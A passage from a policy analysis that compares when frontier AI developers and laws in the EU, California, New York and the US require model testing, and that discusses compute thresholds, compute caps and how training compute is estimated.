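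Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that little in version 3 now binds the company. There is a good deal of support for this in the text. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap, a public plan for improving its protections, "not hard commitments". It can depart from the safeguards described in a risk report as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

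The firm obligations that remain are mostly procedural. Anthropic must publish the reports and show full versions to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating the risk to justify going ahead. Outside reviewers must examine a report that covers highly capable models if Anthropic has withheld information that matters for judging the risk.

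Anthropic responds that openness can partly substitute for a binding promise. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It expects public goals to push teams into difficult work, as it believes the earlier policy did. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic might pause even outside the listed situations, and version 3.4 states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so.

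A promise to consider a pause is much weaker than a promise to pause, so Mowshowitz is right about the substance. But the old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could revise its policy and did so before the commitment became too hard to keep. Anthropic's collective action argument is a good reason to want rules that bind every developer, but it is a weaker explanation of why the company couldn't keep a firm promise with a narrow exception for reckless competitors and publish the evidence whenever it used the exception.

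### OpenAI's move from intervals to deployments

OpenAI set the shortest of the three compute intervals in its 2023 draft. It planned to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

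Forecasts could trigger the same limits before any test could find the ability in question. In one hypothetical scenario in the draft, staff discover a much better prompting technique and calculate that a model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards can bring the risk back to high or below.

Version 2 ties testing mainly to what OpenAI calls covered deployments, which are new or updated deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed in a safeguards report. They include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any system that can act on its own and substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. An old model can also qualify if OpenAI publishes its weights or adds major features, or if a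 small update brings an unexpectedly large gain. For a model still in development, OpenAI chooses a checkpoint to test if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI observed in the same document that advances in reasoning could bring new abilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often. A compute interval would miss many of those gains, so there was a good case for testing the models customers would get. The drawback is less certainty about models in training. Under the old draft, a doubling of effective compute was enough to require a test, whereas testing a checkpoint now depends on OpenAI's own forecast.

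Before a covered deployment, staff run automated tests with warning scores they set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as work by outside experts or a biology lab experiment. The group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and OpenAI must secure it against theft during development. If the High ability is in cyberattacks, the model also needs protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can be hard to tell whether a model is Critical. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*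 (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The 2025 framework leaves such decisions to a judgement of all the evidence. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI published that governance framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Legal compute thresholds help determine which models the governance framework covers, but they don't affect which models the Preparedness Framework covers.

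The governance framework requires tests before deployment. Every six months, OpenAI must also decide whether to update the risk report on each of its most capable models. OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies under the European rules as similarly safe or safer. This review may therefore not lead to more testing. The company "may from time to time" also run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed.

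### Google DeepMind's move to the first external release

In 2024 Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would design early warning tests with a safety buffer wide enough to last until the next round. The forum post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* points out that this was an aim and not a commitment. The post also takes the framework to mean a buffer of at least sixfold. A buffer of exactly sixfold would leave no room for better prompts and tools.

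By September 2025, when Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the main trigger for an assessment was the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needed another assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. METR quotes Google DeepMind's explanation that such a change might undermine the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

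Version 3.1 turned that explanation into a second condition. Google DeepMind now repeats the full assessment only if the model has materially improved and the improvement could materially undermine the case for its safety. A large gain in an ability that the company considers harmless no longer requires a new assessment. This saves effort, but the company has to judge how dangerous a gain is before the full tests that would help to show it. To inform that judgement, staff look at the model's size and general benchmark scores after post-training, and may run light versions of the danger tests.

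Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one as a safety buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If the model is far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is reasonable when a test was too sensitive, but the decision would be more convincing if an outsider had to agree.

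Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers. It requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. Security against theft is the only requirement that can also delay further development, and the company may decide that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

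### Three thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies treat the automation of AI research as a danger because it could bring about the other dangers very quickly, but they have found it hard to define. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and continuing the trend would probably lead to still faster acceleration. To count as a doubling, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without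 significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, as much as in two normal years. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

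The definition deliberately excludes the case where AI progress would have slowed to half its previous rate, but help from AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that whatever was slowing progress might keep cancelling out the help from AI, so the trend could well continue without accelerating. Anthropic is trying to catch the point at which AI improves itself faster and faster, which it admits has been difficult to pin down.

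The policy's use of the word "expect" matters because an expected doubling could give the company time to prepare, whereas an observed one confirms that the acceleration is already under way. But the policy doesn't specify how confident an expectation must be to count, so two careful people with the same data could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The other two thresholds would be reached later. OpenAI's Critical level applies when an AI agent has superhuman research ability, or when improving models by one generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting it. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster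 than in the past, but the company gives no figure for "substantially". A higher level applies when AI can do the work of any of the company's teams for improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

The companies also attach different consequences to reaching their thresholds. OpenAI's high threshold leads to a halt in development until the company has specified safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security, while stressing that the whole industry needs to adopt its highest recommended level. Anthropic's lower threshold triggers plans for extensive logging of internal AI work and for ambitious security research, the promises about competitors and, if the company redacts a report heavily, an outside review. Some difference in the thresholds makes sense, because a false alarm is more disruptive when it stops work. A policy could combine the advantages of both approaches by requiring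 preparation at an early threshold and a halt at a later one. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

### Other schedules and developers behind the frontier

Several other companies use designs that the three largest don't. Naver, a South Korean company quoted in METR's comparison, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. It treats the amount of computing as one indicator of that increase.

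Microsoft runs light tests, which it calls leading indicator assessments, during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. It repeats them at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. A model that shows frontier-level ability then goes through a deeper assessment. This schedule covers more of a model's life than a test at release does, and using light tests limits the work involved. But the testing clause doesn't set how many tests Microsoft must run during pretraining, so one early test might be enough to satisfy it.

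Meta starts by testing a first checkpoint and tests further if the model performs well enough on the relevant abilities. Amazon tests during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve a model's underlying abilities. Neither company quantifies these intervals.

METR also finds that companies that have not yet built frontier models tend to put off intensive testing until their models come close to the frontier. The coding company Magic, for example, sets its threshold at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If a model scores above that at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy before it does substantial further development or releases the model. If adequate tests aren't ready by then, Magic will halt development until they are.

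G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that one of its models is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. If preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 carries out an in-depth evaluation.

Both designs let a smaller developer avoid repeating work that a larger one has already done, but their reliability depends on the quality of the comparison. A programming score is a weak guide to biological knowledge, so a model trained heavily on biology could be dangerous well before it reached Magic's threshold score. G42's rule handles that case better because it uses benchmarks relevant to each danger, but it depends on whether the earlier evaluation elicited the outside model's full ability. A company at the frontier can't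 rely on this method because no stronger model exists for comparison.

### The twelve policies as a group

In December 2025, by METR's count, nine of the twelve published policies stated when or how often the company would evaluate its models, and those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. METR counted generously, including Amazon's promise of evaluations "on an ongoing basis" alongside Anthropic's fourfold rule. Three of the nine, from Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft, set an interval in months or by how much a model had grown, and Magic's set a benchmark score that would trigger evaluation. The other five relied on stages of development or on a judgement that a model had changed enough. Anthropic has since replaced its testing interval with a schedule for reports.

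A testing schedule matters most when a bad result can stop work. Eight of the policies had conditions for halting development, and seven of those also stated when to test. The eighth, NVIDIA's, included a plan to pause development when necessary but no schedule for the tests that might show a pause was needed. Naver and Amazon stated when they would test and when they would halt a deployment, but gave no conditions for halting development.

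At the largest companies, the safeguards that a test result requires can now also depend on what competitors have released. OpenAI allowed for this ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, but it must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the risk of releasing its own is acceptable.

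A policy's wording is poor evidence of how much testing a company does. A company may test more often than it has promised, and Google DeepMind expressly allows for more frequent tests if progress speeds up. A company may also miss a promised test or put little effort into elicitation. But the wording does determine how easily anyone could catch a lapse. Since 2023, the three largest companies have moved from rules about timing, such as a test at every doubling, towards standards such as "significantly more capable" and "meaningful new capabilities". An auditor with access to the training records could have checked whether OpenAI ran a test when effective compute doubled, but would find it much harder to prove that the company was wrong to think a deployment had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

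## What laws and legislative proposals require, and at what point

Laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute to determine which developers they cover, and an event or a date to determine when each duty applies. For example, California law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, but no law now in force requires the developer to test the model when the run passes that threshold.

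| Instrument and status | Compute figure | Other scope tests | Main duties | When due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act. In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add smaller models; developers can contest the presumption | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Notice within two weeks of meeting the figure or learning that the model will meet it |
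| EU Code of Practice. Voluntary; published July 2025 | As in the Act | Developer has signed | Light tests; full assessment; updated reports | At chosen trigger points; before market release; at least every six months for the most capable models |
| California SB 53. In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; summarise internal-use risk | At or before release; every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
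| New York RAISE Act. Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US executive order of 2023. Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Separate test for large computing clusters | Report training plans, security and test results | On a continuing basis |
| California SB 1047. Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, security and means of shutdown; risk assessment | Before training; before use or release |
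| US executive order of June 2026. Voluntary | None | Classified test of cyber ability | Give the government access | Up to 30 days before release to other partners |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version. In House committee | 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending | Report on new models; audit; outside assessment | At or before release; yearly; at least every six months |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Proposed | 10^26 operations | None | Take part in government testing | Before release |

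Suppose a large developer decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It starts the run in May, gives the finished model to its staff on 1 September and releases it worldwide on 1 December. It must notify the European Commission by 15 March. From September it must regularly send California a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, and it must publish a report on the model by 1 December. If it has signed the European Code, it must also finish a full assessment by then. Between March and September, it has to run tests only if it has signed the Code, and these are light tests at points it has chosen itself.

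### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold because of its abilities, its number of users or other criteria. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, unless Parliament or the member states object.

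The Commission's guidelines add two more compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

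Notification is the earliest duty in any of these laws. The developer has two weeks to notify from the day it learns that its model will pass the compute threshold. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due before training begins. This gives officials time to ask questions, but the developer doesn't have to have tested anything by then.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have two more years to comply, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (*European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice*, 2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

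The Act requires evaluations but doesn't specify when, so the Code of Practice covers their timing. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to run light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering). Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin shows in its timeline of the Code. They then send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that OpenAI lists in its governance framework.

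The Code is the only instrument in the table that calls for tests during the training run. It allows both of the triggers that company policies have used, so a developer could test at every fourfold increase in compute, as Anthropic's policy once required, or every month. But a developer could also propose a single light test at the end of pretraining, and the AI Office would have to argue that this was too little.

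For full evaluations, the chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks. That is four weeks, close to the month Anthropic used to allow itself. This period suits a finished model better than one in training. In the 96-day run described earlier, a four-week test begun on day 24 ends on day 52, when the model has had more than twice the compute of the checkpoint being tested. Light tests can finish sooner, so they are a sensible choice during the run if their safety buffer is wide enough.

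According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code also requires that every systemic risk be at an acceptable level before a developer releases a model. Each developer decides what level is acceptable, but must define it beforehand in measurable tiers of capability. This makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch, but a developer can still set a lax one at the start.

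### American measures before 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Developers above it had to share safety test results with the Commerce Department, and companies had to report large computing clusters (SC Media, *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*). In September 2024 the department proposed to collect the reports every quarter and to include training runs planned for the next six months, so officials would have known about a run before it started. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposed rule took effect.

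California's SB 1047 would have required safeguards and risk assessments as well as reports. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe. The bill would have prohibited use or release if an unreasonable risk remained.

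Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 but differs mainly in the burden it places on developers above it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

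### California and New York

According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer therefore can't stay below 10^26 operations by moving work from pretraining into later stages. Every developer above this threshold must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state's emergency services office summaries every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a developer can choose another reasonable schedule for these summaries if it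 informs the office in writing.

The law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it assesses risk, and then to do what it described. It does not list required tests or set a deadline for running them. A promise to test at every doubling of effective compute would therefore be enforceable, while a promise to test models that are "significantly more capable" carries much less legal risk. Coglianese and Lazer's warning about plans that firms must carry out applies here, because the law gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

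California's approach is easier to defend as a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, presents it as a response to the dilemma that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Companies design their own practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check them. According to the report, how well this works will depend partly on how much detail a framework must include. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

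New York's RAISE Act ended up nearly the same as California's law. It originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition of a covered model. It also replaces the training-cost test with a $500 million revenue test, as the National Law Review explained in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A cost test loosens as computing gets cheaper, because a model of the same size eventually costs less than the limit. A revenue test avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure any property of the model.

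New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This could matter more than the differences in wording, because the office might be able to specify what the statute leaves to companies.

### The federal executive branch in 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 defines the models it covers by measured capability, with no compute threshold. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, published on the legal site Mondaq, reports that earlier drafts allowed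 90 days.

The arrangement is voluntary, and thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government a week would still be within the terms. The White House finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developer has to release the results or say whether the developer took part. Without knowing the benchmark or the passing score, outsiders can't tell which models should have gone through the process.

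The administration can also act outside the framework. On 12 June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and it lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In August five Democratic senators criticised this approach as ad hoc and unpredictable and asked for a public process set out in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Part of their concern was that customers who fear a sudden loss of access may choose Chinese models instead.

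In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls during both training and deployment. Under deadlines set afterwards, the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines could bring action sooner than most bills before Congress would, but nobody can enforce them.

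### Bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most elaborate set of triggers. It defines the basic class of developer by compute, and two higher classes by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Every covered developer must publish a report at or before release. Large developers must also have a yearly audit and, normally every three months, provide a summary of the risks from internal use. Very large developers must hire a licensed outside organisation, which assesses them continuously and reports at least every six months.

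A developer enters a higher class only if it meets both financial tests. A start-up that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore avoid the audit and the internal-use summaries. It would not have to produce a report either, because it released nothing, but it would still have to report serious incidents. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal handles this case better because a developer of very large models has to meet only one of its two financial tests. Those tests are yearly AI revenue above $500 million and yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

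The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The bill also tells them to set a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for more efficient algorithms, which may require a lower threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, and the law would not cover the new model. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that changing the threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require a joint resolution of Congress.

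The strongest power in the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, provisional orders would last 45 days and final ones 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The secretary could use this power during training, but only if someone noticed the danger then. For very large developers, that would probably be the outside assessor, which must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. For other developers, officials would depend mostly on reports from the company.

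By December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two stronger proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state obligations in the areas it covered, but the revision would let states keep more protective laws (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ on what must happen before it can block one.

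The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, based on tests by independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government evaluators inside the companies testing models before internal as well as external deployment. In the example at the start of this section, this moves the first compulsory test from 1 December to 1 September. Models would also have to meet government safety standards under the SAFE AI Act. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

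The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on development inputs such as compute. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect, though emergency orders would be available almost immediately. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months.

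Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose a narrower rule in their American AI Security Act. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release or after a substantial modification, and the agency could extend the review by 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model or keep it in use, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would make review compulsory, whereas the June order set only a maximum length for voluntary review. The deadline would protect developers from open-ended delay, but it would also allow unreviewed models to be released when the agency is short of staff.

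Safety requirements that apply only after a model's release can miss some of the dangers that have moved Congress to act. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The act would probably not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

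Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically review each developer and its models. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

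In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considered the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers. Bullock also acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied to critics that a court could act quickly in an emergency, and that the draft would let the court stop internal use as well as release. Mowshowitz accepts that covering internal use is a big improvement, but argues that for irreversible dangers the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. His order seems right for a short suspension, since a mistaken one causes a delay of weeks and can be reversed. The case for requiring a judge's approval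 first gets stronger as the suspension gets longer, and the 45-day limit in the July FRONTIER Act is one way to combine fast government action with a role for the courts.

### Limits on compute itself

Most of these measures use compute to decide who must test and report, but a few proposals limit how developers may use it. One reason is that a developer knows the size of a training run before starting it, but might discover that it had broken a ban defined by capability only when it tested the finished model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent capability-based ban on systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", among other criteria, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

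The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would cap training runs. A fixed cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty allows runs of up to 10^25 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To keep permitted models at the same level, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. They could instead restrict research on algorithms, but inspectors would find that much harder to observe than a large training run.

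Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the research as well by capping the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. The cap covers training runs, experiments with algorithms and data, and the internal use of AI for either. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without the limit. With the limit, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company keeps its chips and much of its income, which makes the limit easier to accept than an order to switch machines off.

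The company would log the chips, time, code and data used by every job. It would then classify each job, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks) and have an outside auditor check them. Work that improves capabilities would count towards the limit even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosure in their SB 53 frameworks and later move it to financial filings or a law with real penalties. They add that the same records could be used to verify a delay before companies use a new model for AI research, such as the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

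They acknowledge that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and that a company could mislabel projects or rent computers elsewhere. They argue that the basic method would fail under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate for a proposed design, so it needs a trial before anyone relies on it in a treaty.

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also allows that research to use more compute as the company's total grows. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute triples every year, capabilities compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. The limit would still slow the company compared with having no limit, but regulators would have to keep tightening it, or cap the absolute amount, to stop the growth.

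The best argument for a hard limit is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous model in time, so it works even if tests miss an ability. It also covers theft and internal use as well as release. If it binds all the leading developers, it solves the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping unilateral promises. Rivals also have a better chance of checking each other's compliance, because large computing centres are easier to find and count than dangerous abilities are to measure.

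However, a cap stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the public loses the benefits of the harmless ones. It can also push developers towards methods that need less training compute. A national cap leaves foreign competitors free to continue, which matters to an administration determined to stay ahead of China. In September 2026, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. His question is a fair reason to examine their motives, but those motives don't determine whether the risk is real.

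The false alarms make a permanent cap at a fixed figure difficult to justify without much better evidence on which models are dangerous. A power to impose a temporary limit, as in the SAFE AI Act, has a stronger case because officials could use it when tests or incidents gave them a reason, and could adjust the limit as algorithms improved. They could enforce the limit only if they already knew how companies were using their chips. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly disclosure, a procedural requirement, would give them this information, and governments could adopt it before they agree on any limit.

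## Measurements: how well training compute tracks capability

Almost every law and bill described above starts from a figure in FLOP, which makes sense only if training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes the fullest case that it is. By 2024, when Heim and Koessler wrote it, researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute increases. Smaller errors usually went with better performance on practical tasks.

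Besides being known before training, compute has other practical advantages. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Using less compute to stay under a threshold normally makes the model worse, so developers have less reason to do it. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming fairly cheap chip rental, so most small firms and universities would stay below either threshold.

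They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Since 2024, the link between compute and capability has become even looser.

### Estimating a model's compute

The standard estimate of pretraining compute for an ordinary language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B has 340 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion tokens, so its estimated compute is 6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure, which is above the EU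 threshold.

The sum leaves out post-training. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the sum should count only the parameters used. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, counting all of them overstates its compute tenfold.

Outsiders often don't know a model's size or how much data it was trained on. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from the hardware and the length of the run or, if those are also unknown, from benchmark scores. When it tried the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the true value behind an estimate of 10^25 could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25, so the estimate can't show which side of the threshold a model is on. Benchmark-based estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute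 tracks capability, because the method assumes that it does.

Developers disclose little about how much compute they use for training. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated nine entries as high-precision and ten as speculative, and marked only Inflection-2's figure as directly reported by the developer. Another 22 models might have been above the threshold.

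In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although developers had since released much stronger models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model. EU officials may know more, since developers have to notify them of large training runs.

### Compute and benchmark scores

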